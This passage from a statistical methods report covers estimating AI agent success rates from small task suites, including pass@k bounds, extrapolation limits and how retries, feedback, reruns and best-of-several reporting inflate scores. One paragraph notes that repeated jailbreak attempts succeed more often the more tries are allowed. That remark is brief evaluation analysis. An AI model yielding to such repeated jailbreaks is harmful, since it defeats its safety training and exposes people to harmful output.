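Ten tasks provide very little information about how much tasks differ. For the company's 50 attempts, with the average held at 60%, a 95% likelihood-based interval for r runs from about 0.04 to 0.6. The estimated chance of success on a task with five successes in five attempts is 66% at the lower end, where the tasks are nearly alike, and 95% at the upper end. The standard error of the overall rate rises from 7 to 13 points across the interval.

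When the data constrain the variation between tasks this weakly, the estimate depends largely on the prior for that variation. *HiBayES* uses an exponential prior with a mean of 10 for the sum of the two Beta parameters, which favours fairly similar tasks. With the average still held at 60%, this prior gives an estimate of about 81% for the tasks with perfect scores in the company's results. An exponential prior with a mean of 1, which favours larger differences, gives about 89%. Mustahsan and colleagues' correlations for most of GAIA imply a sum below 1, so the second prior is at least as reasonable for an agent suite.

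Evaluators can hardly check the shape of the distribution either. Suppose that 60% of tasks have a success probability of 85% and the other 40% have a success probability of 25%. The company's results are as probable under this two-group model as under Beta(1.5, 1), to within a fraction of a percent. But the two models give different answers to questions a user might care about. For example, the average chance of twenty successes in a row on a task is 7% under the Beta distribution and 2% under the two-group model. NIST lists the ability to check some assumptions as an advantage of mixed models, but with ten tasks such a check has almost no power.

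A single number may also be too little to describe an agent's ability. In the Rasch model, and in the two-parameter model with positive discriminations, the more able of two agents is more likely to pass each task. The Bank-World results would be extremely unlikely under either model, whatever the agents' abilities, because Sol always passed the beneficiary check that Grok always failed, and Grok usually passed the loan review that Sol always failed. A model with two abilities, perhaps one for checking and another for reading contracts, would fit better, but ten tasks are too few to estimate the extra parameters reliably.

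Hardy and colleagues found a similar problem with harnesses, which they call scaffolds. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and measured how reliably a ranking would carry over to new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed model and scaffold combinations, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models, because a scaffold that suits one model can hinder another. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. This is a problem for anyone who attributes an agent's ability to its underlying model, but not for someone buying a finished agent, which comes with its scaffold.

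The usual reply to the objection about priors is a sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator fits the model under several defensible priors and reports how the answer changes. If a buyer needs at least a 70% chance of success on a task, the estimates of 81% and 89% lead to the same decision. If the buyer needs 85%, the estimates lead to different decisions, and the evaluator should report that the results can't show whether the requirement is met. The analysis takes almost no extra work and lets readers see when a conclusion depends on the prior, but it can't narrow the range of estimates.

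### Difficulties learned from other agents

Calibrating the tasks on other agents adds information. The evaluator fits an item response model to the results of many earlier agents, treats the resulting difficulties and discriminations as known, and estimates only the new agent's ability. Ten results are much better suited to estimating one unknown than eleven or twenty-one. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* follows this approach, then converts the ability into a predicted score on the full benchmark using a curve fitted to the earlier agents.

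Calibration also lets evaluators predict an agent's success rate on a different mix of tasks. Suppose earlier agents' results show that the company's ten tasks all have difficulty 0, and that a buyer's own tasks have difficulty 2. If the agent solved nine of the ten in single attempts, its estimated ability is ln(9), or 2.2, and its predicted success rate on the buyer's tasks is 55%. Wilson's interval for 9 of 10, 59.6% to 98.2%, becomes 17% to 88% on the harder tasks. The advertised 90% is therefore probably far too optimistic for the buyer's tasks, but the interval is too wide to show whether the agent will usually succeed on them.

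The calculation assumes that the tasks that were hard for earlier agents are also hard for the new one. This assumption may fail because a new agent is often stronger or has training that the earlier agents lacked. Tironi and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues of methods that predict a full benchmark score from a small subset of items. Many of these methods use earlier models' results. When the new model was stronger than the models used for calibration, the methods studied rarely beat the plain average of a random sample. Calibration is therefore safest for a new version of a familiar agent. A few repeated attempts can show that the assumption may be wrong, for instance if the agent keeps failing tasks that should be easy for it.

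### When a simple interval is enough

If the company made only one attempt at each task (N = 1), the Beta-binomial model reduces to the ordinary binomial model, so 9 successes in 10 tasks give the intervals already calculated. A mixed model fitted to the same data could mislead. An average success rate of 90% corresponds to 90% on a task of average difficulty if all tasks are equally difficult, but to about 97% if their log-odds of success have a standard deviation of 2. Single attempts by one agent don't provide evidence about which is true, so the choice between them would depend entirely on the prior.

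An evaluator who wants only the overall success rate for one agent, with the same number of attempts at every task, can use Wilson's formula, with the effective sample size if there are repeats. A model of task difficulty becomes worthwhile when the numbers of attempts are very unequal, when agents have attempted overlapping but different sets of tasks, or when the user needs estimates for particular tasks. Even then, a model for a suite of ten tasks requires either results from many other agents or a published sensitivity analysis.

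## How a success rate changes with the number of attempts allowed

Suppose the company counted a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeded, so that K is its retry budget and the 90% estimates pass@K. Suppose also that every attempt is a fresh start and that attempts at the same task are independent. An agent with success probability p fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. If all ten tasks are equally hard, a pass@K of P therefore corresponds to a single-attempt success rate of

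1 − (1 − P)^(1/K).

For P = 0.9, this is about 54% with three attempts, 37% with five and 21% with ten.

Real tasks are rarely equally hard, so the formula can be far off. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent built on the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, with 250 attempts at each software fault in SWE-bench Lite. The agent's success rate was 15.9% with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. From the single-attempt rate, the formula would give 58% with five attempts and practically 100% with 250.

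### Bounds on the single-attempt rate

Without the assumption of equal difficulty, pass@K no longer determines pass@1, but it still limits it. Let p̄ be the average of the success probabilities p_i, which is pass@1. The function (1 − p)^K is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

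average of (1 − p_i)^K ≥ (1 − p̄)^K.

The left side is the share of tasks that K attempts fail to solve, 1 − P. Taking the Kth root of both sides and rearranging gives a lower bound on p̄. The upper bound needs no algebra, because K attempts succeed at least as often as one. Together,

1 − (1 − P)^(1/K) ≤ pass@1 ≤ P.

The lower bound is exact when all tasks are equally hard. The upper bound is exact when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, as Agent A does. Since both cases are possible, P and K alone can't give a narrower range.

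Published results that include both rates show where real agents fall. The banking figures come from Rupawalla's eight attempts at each of 25 tasks.

| Agent and suite | K | pass@K | Bounds on pass@1 | Measured pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3, E-Bench | 3 | 87.62% | 50.2% to 87.6% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek, SWE-bench Lite | 5 | 29.6% | 6.8% to 29.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Bank-World (single-turn) | 8 | 76% | 16.3% to 76% | 38.5% |
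| DeepSeek, SWE-bench Lite | 250 | 56% | 0.3% to 56% | 15.9% |

All four measured rates are well inside the bounds, so neither end is a good guess for an agent whose pass@1 is missing.

The bounds require the true value of P, but the company can only estimate it from ten tasks. Each task is either solved within K attempts or not, so the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 9 of 10, 55.5% to 99.7%, applies to pass@K. Putting its lower end into the lower bound and its upper end into the upper bound gives a range for pass@1 with at least 95% coverage.

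| Attempts allowed | Bounds on pass@1 if pass@K is exactly 90% | With sampling error from ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 3 | 54% to 90% | 24% to 99.7% |
| 5 | 37% to 90% | 15% to 99.7% |
| 10 | 21% to 90% | 8% to 99.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% to 90% | 0.8% to 99.7% |

### When nobody reports the number of attempts

For large K, the lower end of the last column is about 0.81/K, which approaches zero as K grows. If the company doesn't disclose K and nothing limits it, "solved 9 of 10 tasks" is compatible with any single-attempt success rate above zero, up to 99.7%.

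A reader who doesn't know K can still set a lower bound if they know its maximum. For example, if the company made at most ten attempts per task, the reader can use the row for ten, because fewer attempts would give a higher lower bound. The upper bound is the same for any number of attempts.

The company might instead have counted a task as solved only if all K attempts succeeded. Since p^K is also convex, pass@1 would then lie between P and P^(1/K) by the same argument, or between 90% and 97.9% for P = 0.9 and five attempts. A reader who doesn't know which rule the company used can't tell whether 90% overestimates or underestimates pass@1.

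Bjarnason and colleagues say that papers on agents too rarely report how many runs a pass@1 score is based on, so readers don't know how precise the score is. Leaving out how many attempts the agent was allowed at each task is worse, because readers then don't know which quantity the percentage estimates.

A report can state its attempt limit in a few sentences. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, specifies three independent attempts per task and defines its score as the share of tasks solved at least once. Each attempt restarts the environment and the agent's history and receives no feedback from earlier attempts. These details let a reader apply the bounds above.

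### Comparing agents at the same budget

Suppose a rival's agent solves 7 of 10 tasks with one attempt each, and the company now discloses that its own agent had ten attempts at each task when it solved 9 of 10. The rival's pass@1 estimate is 70%. Ignoring sampling error, the company's could be anywhere from 21% to 90%, so either agent could be better at one attempt. With sampling error, the ranges are 35% to 93% for the rival and 8% to 99.7% for the company.

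The ranking at ten attempts is equally uncertain. With a pass@1 of 70%, the rival could have a pass@10 anywhere from 70%, if its three failures were on tasks it can never solve, to more than 99.99%, if they were due to bad luck.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a weaker model more attempts than two stronger ones to show how much retries can help. In the same harness, DeepSeek solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite with five attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and GPT-4o 24.0% with one. DeepSeek's single-attempt rate was 15.9%, the lowest of the three.

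Budget normalization means restating both results at the same number of attempts, k. If the evaluators recorded the outcome of every attempt, they can estimate pass@k directly for any k up to the smallest number of attempts made at any task. For example, the company's agent might have succeeded 10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times in ten attempts at each of its ten tasks. The standard estimator then gives a pass@1 of 49%, a pass@3 of 73% and a pass@10 of 90%. At one attempt per task, the company's agent scores 49% and the rival's scores 70%.

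The evaluator must calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Putting the overall success rate of 49% into 1 − (1 − p)^3 gives 87% instead of the correct 73%, because it assumes that all tasks are equally difficult.

Some evaluators stop at the first success to save money, which rules out the standard estimator. They can still estimate pass@k if they record which attempt succeeded, because the share of tasks solved by attempt k is an unbiased estimate of it. If nine of ten tasks were solved, on attempts 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, the estimates are 30% for one attempt, 60% for three and 70% for five.

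When a company publishes only its total for K attempts, Jensen's inequality still gives bounds at any smaller k:

1 − (1 − P)^(k/K) ≤ pass@k ≤ P.

A pass@10 of 90% thus implies a pass@5 between 68% and 90%. The bounds are tighter when the two budgets are closer.

The number of attempts allowed can change which agent scores higher. On the 250 security tasks of *CWE-bench*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 6.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra at one attempt but slightly ahead at four, 73.6% to 72.8%. That lead is only two tasks, so the agents are effectively tied. DeepSeek had more to gain from retries because it solved 92 tasks on some attempts but not others, compared with 44 for GPT-6 Astra.

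Milletarì and Kundu found a similar effect when they compared a model before and after further training, on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. Training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 points, depending on the setting. With five attempts, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty the two versions were almost indistinguishable. Comparing them only at twenty attempts would have hidden a real improvement for users who get one attempt. The common k should therefore be the number of attempts the user will allow.

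### The sampling error of pass@k

The pass@k estimator averages over all groups of k attempts that an evaluator can form from the N recorded ones. Many of these groups share attempts, so their results are correlated. With q = 1 − p, Milletarì and Kundu's formulas give the exact variance for one task as

Σ h(r) × [q^(2k−r) − q^(2k)], summed over r from 1 to k,

where h(r) = C(k, r) C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k) is the probability that two groups, each picked at random, have exactly r attempts in common.

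For k = 1, the variance is p(1 − p)/N. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that for k = N it is q^N(1 − q^N), where q = 1 − p. With ten attempts at a task that the agent solves 20% of the time, the standard error is 13 points for pass@1 and 31 points for pass@10. When k = N, the estimate for each task is either 0 or 1, so the error is largest when k attempts have an even chance of solving the task.

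Recording more than k attempts per task considerably reduces the standard error of pass@k. For pass@5 on ten tasks that each have a 20% success rate, the standard errors for the fixed-suite rate are as follows.

| Attempts recorded per task | Standard error of pass@5 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14.8 points |
| 10 | 9.1 points |
| 20 | 6.1 points |

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, recommends recording two to four times as many attempts as k. It supports this rule with worst-case 95% margins of error, which were at most 2 points on a benchmark of 974 programming problems. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so it would be about 20 points on ten tasks with the same settings. The rule is reasonable for a large benchmark but doesn't guarantee a precise estimate on a small suite.

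If evaluators know roughly how hard the tasks are, they can also assign the extra attempts to the tasks where they most improve the estimate. Kazdan and colleagues show that, when there are many attempts, the best number of attempts per task for estimating pass@k is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the task's success rate. For k = 1 this is Neyman allocation, which gives the most attempts to tasks with a 50% success rate. For pass@10, tasks with a 5% success rate should get the most.

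Since p is unknown, evaluators have to use the observed share c/N in the variance formula. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, the estimated error is then zero for any task with no successes or no failures, although neither result proves that p is 0 or 1. In a suite of ten tasks, this may happen for several.

The formula also covers only chance variation between attempts, so it gives a standard error for the fixed-suite rate. To get one for the task-population rate, the evaluator can calculate pass@k for each task and divide the standard deviation of these values by √M, as for pass@1. With the company's counts (10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0), the standard errors are 11 points for pass@1 and pass@3 and 10 points for pass@10.

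### Predicting success with more attempts

A user may want to know how often an agent would succeed if allowed a hundred attempts when the evaluator recorded only ten. The standard estimator is undefined when the number of attempts allowed (k) exceeds the number recorded (N), and Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that changing the estimator would not solve the problem.

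Tasks can be treated as random draws from a population, with p the agent's chance of solving a given task in one attempt. With N attempts per task, even an unlimited number of tasks would show only how often the agent succeeds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N times. These frequencies determine the first N moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^N) and carry no further information about it. Because pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, it depends only on the first k moments. Such data therefore determine pass@k when k is at most N, but generally not when k is larger.

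The proof starts from the probability of c successes in N attempts, C(N, c) p^c (1 − p)^(N−c), which is a polynomial of degree N in p. The N + 1 such polynomials are a basis for all polynomials of degree N or less, so knowing their averages is equivalent to knowing the first N moments. Singh and Singh then add a small multiple of a Legendre polynomial of degree N + 1 to a uniform difficulty distribution. The product of this Legendre polynomial with any polynomial of lower degree integrates to zero, so adding it leaves the frequency of every success count unchanged, but it alters pass@k for every k above N.

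For example, three attempts per task can't distinguish between the following two populations, no matter how many tasks the evaluator tries. In one, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the other, half the tasks have a success probability of 21.1% and half have 78.9%. In both populations, a task is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or 3 successes.

| Attempts allowed | Evenly spread difficulty | Two groups of tasks |
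|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 85.7% | 88.0% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 99.6% |

The forecasts are still close at six attempts, but at twenty, failures are about eleven times as common in the first population as in the second. This pattern fits a rule of thumb from ecology for predicting how many new species researchers would find by collecting more specimens. *STADS* (2018), which applies the same statistics to finding software faults, gives the rule as extrapolating to no more than twice the sample size. By that rule, the company could use ten attempts per task to forecast pass@20 but not pass@100.

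The theorem doesn't apply if repeated attempts at a task always give the same result, however many tasks the evaluator tries. Every success probability must then be 0 or 1, so pass@k is the same for all k. The theorem also concerns only random tasks and their pooled counts. In a fixed suite, the evaluator can keep a separate count for each task and, with enough attempts, could learn every p_i. Ten attempts aren't enough, because a task with no successes in ten might be impossible, or it might have a 25% success rate and be almost certain to succeed at least once in a hundred attempts.

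Singh and Singh measured the ambiguity using Brown, Juravsky and colleagues' published data, which include 10,000 attempts at each problem. They chose four combinations of model and benchmark, from mathematics (MATH and GSM8K) and competitive programming (CodeContests), and treated the observed success rates as the true ones. They then calculated every failure rate at 1,000 attempts that would be compatible with the results of 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of such problems.

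| Benchmark and model | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

Across the four cases, the highest compatible failure rate with 16 attempts ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the range of compatible rates was narrow in every case. The four cases aren't a random sample of evaluations, so they don't show how often 64 attempts would be enough.

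The ranges also leave out the sampling error from a limited number of tasks, which is large in a small suite. Singh and Singh offer a simple interval that accounts for this error and has guaranteed coverage. If the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of tasks with no success in N attempts is a to b, the interval for the failure rate at a larger k is a^(k/N) to b. The company's agent failed all ten attempts on one of its ten tasks, so a is 0.25% and b is 44.5%. The interval for its pass@100 is therefore 55.5% to practically 100%. The lower end is the same as for pass@10, so the results from ten tasks don't guarantee that the extra ninety attempts would help.

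### Forecasts that assume a shape

Forecasters can narrow their estimates by assuming a shape for either the success curve or the distribution of difficulty. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues fitted the success curve and found that the logarithm of pass@k often approximately follows a power law, a × k^b, over several orders of magnitude. The fit was noticeably worse on a set of formal mathematics proofs.

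In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why a power law appears when the failure rate on any one task, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, which is much faster. They proved that the average failure rate follows a power law k^(−b) for large k if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Most of the average failure rate then comes from very hard tasks, which remain unsolved long after the agent has solved the others. For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1).

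An exception in their data supports this explanation. For most models, the success rate of repeated jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training) followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B it rose faster. Every harmful request eventually succeeded against that model, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

Kazdan and colleagues argue against fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. Estimates at different k come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and their variances differ. The line also assumes a power law, which may appear only at values of k larger than the evaluator has observed. In the researchers' tests, the fitted line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

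They fit a Beta-binomial model to the success counts instead, then calculate pass@k from the fitted difficulty distribution. They also divide attempts unevenly among tasks. Each new attempt goes to a task with the fewest successes so far, and if several tie, to one of those with the fewest attempts. On the 10,000-attempt data, this combination gave the most accurate forecasts across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

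This is good evidence for the method on similar benchmarks with over a hundred problems. The counts don't show how many tasks have success probabilities too small to measure, so the method relies on an assumed Beta distribution to estimate this. If the assumption is wrong, more attempts at the same tasks won't necessarily correct the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues note that the forecast converges on the pass@k of the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may differ from the true pass@k.

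Singh and Singh found one GSM8K problem with a success rate of 13 in 10,000, while every other problem's rate was above 20%. A Beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts per problem gave almost no probability to such an isolated low rate. It forecast a failure rate of 0.001% at 1,000 attempts, which was about 200 times too low. In the other three cases, the forecast was 6% to 43% too high. They gave every problem the same number of attempts, so they tested the Beta assumption but not uneven allocation, which would have given the hard problem many more attempts.

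They recommend that evaluators label such forecasts as dependent on a model and publish them beside the range that the data allow. The range matters for a small suite because it can be wide. The previous section's Beta(1.5, 1) and two-group models fit 30 successes in 50 attempts equally well, but the first predicts that 1.4% of tasks would remain unsolved after twenty attempts, and the second predicts 0.13%. If the one task with no successes is impossible and is typical of a tenth of the population, at least 10% of tasks would remain unsolved however many attempts the user allowed.

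### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose ranking models by a Bayesian estimate of the single-attempt success rate instead. In the pass-or-fail version, each task's success probability starts with its own uniform prior. After c successes in N attempts, its posterior mean is (c + 1)/(N + 2), and the score is the average of these means. The posterior standard deviation of the score also has an exact formula:

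(1/M) × √( Σ (c_i + 1)(N − c_i + 1) / [(N + 2)²(N + 3)] ).

The method extends to graded outcomes, such as partial credit or a refusal, by replacing the Beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes it to several categories.

Hariri and colleagues tested how many attempts each metric needed before its ranking of eleven models settled on the ranking from all 80 attempts, using questions from four mathematics competitions. On one competition, their score needed 44 attempts per question on average and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On a third, the ranking didn't settle within 80 attempts. In a simulation with 30 questions, the method needed about 200 attempts per question to correctly rank two models with true rates of 60.8% and 62.1% with 95% confidence.

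The comparison favours Hariri and colleagues' score, because the reference ranking is based on average single-attempt success. When every model gets the same number of attempts, their score always gives the same ranking as the plain average. The experiment therefore shows that pass@k is a noisy way to rank agents by pass@1, but not that it is a poor measure for someone who will allow retries. CWE-bench and Bank-World show that the pass@k and pass@1 rankings can differ for reasons other than noise. Hariri and colleagues also criticise pass@k for lacking an exact variance formula, but Milletarì and Kundu provide one.

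Having few attempts per task creates a more serious problem. When 9 of 10 tasks are solved with one attempt each, the Bayesian score is 63%, with an approximate 95% interval of 49% to 78%, which excludes the observed 90%. This happens because ten separate uniform priors together imply that the average is probably between 32% and 68%, although each prior looks uninformative, and one attempt per task provides too little data to overcome that. Adding tasks makes the problem worse, since for 90 of 100 the score is still 63% but the interval narrows to 59% to 68%.

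If every agent makes the same number of attempts, the ranking stays the same because all the scores shrink towards 50% in the same proportion, but it may change if the numbers differ. An agent that solves seven of ten tasks in all ten attempts and never solves the other three scores 67%, while an agent that solves nine of the ten in single attempts scores 63%. Evaluators with few attempts per task would do better with the Beta-binomial model, which uses the whole suite to estimate how tasks vary, or with a single uniform prior on the overall rate, which gives an interval of 59% to 98% for nine successes in ten.

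## What counts as an attempt, and comparing agents by cost

Suppose the company adds that its agent solved 9 of 10 tasks "with up to five attempts each". The 90% is still ambiguous, because evaluators use "attempt" and "retry" for several different practices. Only some of these practices produce the independent attempts that the pass@k formulas require.

| Practice | Do the pass@k formulas apply? |
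|---|---|
| Restart from scratch after each failure | Yes |
| Produce several independent candidates and let the grader pick | Yes |
| Produce several candidates and let the agent pick | No, the whole procedure is one attempt |
| Continue after seeing the grader's verdict | No |
| Rerun after an infrastructure fault | Yes, if faults are unrelated to how the run was going |
| Rerun the whole suite and publish the best score | No |
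| Tune the prompt on the test tasks | Only for the fixed-suite rate, in fresh runs after the tuning |

### Who picks the answer

Five independent attempts give the same pass@5 whether they run in sequence or in parallel, provided the grader counts the task as solved if any attempt is correct. If the agent has to choose which candidate to submit, the whole procedure is one attempt by a more expensive agent, and its success rate is a pass@1. This rate can't exceed the candidates' pass@5 and may be much lower. Codex-S, for example, lost most of the benefit of its 100 samples when it had to choose one itself.

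In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, let models submit up to 999 answers within one run and counted the run as solved if any answer was correct. They also rescored the runs in which models received no feedback, using only the first or last answer. Solve rates fell on most of their five main benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, where models kept their correct answers.

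### Retries with feedback

An agent that is told its answer was wrong can rule that answer out, so its next attempt isn't independent of the last. McFadyen and colleagues found that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, further submissions raised the share solved by 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. They had excluded multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying each option. On three of the other four benchmarks, this feedback made no statistically clear difference.

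Some evaluators allow several submissions within what they report as one attempt. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) allow up to three per attempt on Cybench, a suite of 39 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string. The extra submissions probably raise the success rate only a little, because such strings are hard to guess, but they could raise it a lot on a task with few possible answers.

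Feedback can also contain advice. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) studied a small model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm to lift or stack cubes. They allowed up to five retries for each of 252 failed programs, resetting the scene each time. With plain resampling, the model recovered from 68.3% of the failures. When each retry came with short instructions chosen by the type of failure, such as "MUST grasp the object before lifting", it recovered from 85.3%. The advantage was still 14.7 percentage points when both methods had the same budget of 5,000 tokens.

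These recovery rates are not pass@5, because they exclude tasks solved on the first try. In a separate test on 700 new scenes, the first program worked in 19.3% of scenes. Six independent attempts at that average rate could solve at most 1 − (1 − 0.193)^6, or 72%. Resampling solved 73.1%, close to that limit, while retries with feedback solved 89.6%. Treating the 89.6% as an ordinary pass@6 would imply a single-attempt rate of at least 31%, compared with the actual 19.3%.

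The extra success didn't depend on information about the particular failure. Instructions chosen for a different type of failure gave a recovery rate of 86.1%, and so did one fixed set of instructions per task. Aphale and Singh then used the fixed instructions from the start, together with a longer general prompt, and first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. "Retrying with feedback" here was largely a way of giving the agent a better prompt after it had failed. In an earlier test, feedback lowered the recovery rate: the model recovered from 56.0% of failures when it wrote critiques of its own programs and from 70.6% with plain resampling. A reader who doesn't know what the agent saw between attempts can't tell whether the formulas overstate or understate its single-attempt rate.

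### Reruns after faults

Evaluators need a rule for runs that end through no fault of the agent, such as when a network fails or a server crashes. *ThunderSync* allows an evaluator to replace an attempt only if an infrastructure fault invalidated it. The replacement must use the same task, model version and random seed, and every rerun stays in the record. If a task remains unavailable, the evaluation counts as incomplete, and the evaluator can't drop the task to improve the score. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets still count as failures.

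Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBENCH*, tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries. They too reran tasks only after network failures, not after bad outcomes or exhausted budgets, and kept one run per task. They point out that the resulting rates don't describe first-attempt reliability.

Customers' connections can fail too, so one reason to count faults against the agent is that the score then describes the service a customer would get. Kassianik and colleagues counted them for MiniMax M3, which scored 76.5% on Cybench with six service failures among its 117 attempts. Excluding those six attempts would have raised the score to about 81%, which describes the agent when the service works.

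Rerunning attempts that hit a fault keeps the pass@k formulas valid only if faults are equally likely in runs that would have succeeded and runs that would have failed. This may not hold, because agents can cause faults themselves, for instance by filling a disk, and long runs have more time to hit one. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs, and another fifth crash the container just before they would have failed. Rerunning every crash until a run finishes would raise the measured success rate from 50% to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a well-defended simulated network "in every completed run". The strength of that result depends on how many runs did not complete, and why.

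### The best of several scores

An agent with a true 70% chance of success on each of ten tasks scores at least 9 in a single run with probability 10 × 0.7^9 × 0.3 + 0.7^10, or about 15%. If a company runs the suite five times and publishes the best score, the chance that the published score is at least 9 is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 55%. The best of five scores averages 8.6, while a single run averages 7.

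Pass@5, which would be 99.8% for this agent, combines successes from different runs, while the best score comes from a single run. If all tasks are equally hard, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate after a score of 9 of 10 is 46% to 94% when the score is known to be the best of five runs, and 55.5% to 99.7% when there was only one run. Publishing the best score favours erratic agents, because an agent that always solves the same tasks gains nothing from reruns.

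Prompt tuning can unintentionally have the same effect. If an engineer tries twenty prompts that make no difference to this agent, there is a 96% chance that at least one will score 9 or more. A fresh run with the winning prompt removes that luck and gives a fair estimate of the fixed-suite rate. It may still overstate the task-population rate, because the prompt can contain advice that suits only these ten tasks. Aphale and Singh found that advice can transfer badly. They instructed their robot to grasp objects at the centre, but a nut-insertion task required a grip on the rim. Recovery on that task was 82.5% with the instructions and 97.5% without them.

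The usual protection is to tune on separate tasks. Aphale and Singh chose their fixed instructions using 40 failures outside the 252 in the test, although some came from the same scenes. A suite of ten tasks is too small to split, so the tuning tasks have to come from elsewhere.

### Stopping at the first success

Suppose the company allowed up to ten attempts per task, stopped at the first success, and solved nine tasks on attempts 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, as in the previous section's log. It made 40 attempts instead of 100, and its pass@1 was 30% because it solved three tasks on the first attempt.

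Dividing the 9 successes by the 40 attempts gives 22.5%, which is not an estimate of pass@1 unless all tasks are equally hard. Otherwise it is too low, because the hard tasks contribute most of the attempts. The log can also be used to estimate pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice in a row, although no task has two recorded successes. A task with success probability p has its first success on attempt 1 with probability p and on attempt 2 with probability p(1 − p), a difference of p². Subtracting the share of tasks first solved on attempt 2 from the share solved on attempt 1 therefore gives an estimate of 30% − 20% = 10%. With ten tasks, the standard error is 23 points, so it is better to keep running attempts after the first success when measuring consistency.

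If the company records only whether each task was solved, it loses all of this information except pass@10, which gives only wide bounds on pass@1. Nobody could calculate what the nine solved tasks cost.

If all ten attempts at every task are recorded, an evaluator can calculate the solved share and the cost for any retry limit up to ten. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) does this by taking the recorded attempts at each task in every possible order, stopping each sequence at the first success or at the limit, and averaging the results. Retries with feedback can't be reordered this way because each depends on the attempts before it, so an evaluator needs them in their original order.

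### Budgets inside one attempt

An attempt ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on tokens, steps, time or money. *ThunderSync* allows 300 steps per attempt but only 16,384 generated tokens, so an agent that used every step could generate an average of about 55 tokens per step. McFadyen and colleagues allow 5 to 30 million tokens, partly because their total includes everything the model reads, and an agent typically rereads its history at every step. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, warns that a score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

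For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared six models' average success at the largest commonly used budget with their average success at a larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
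| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Some of the gains come from extra submissions, which a larger budget allows. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models saw the verdict and 8.3 when they didn't.

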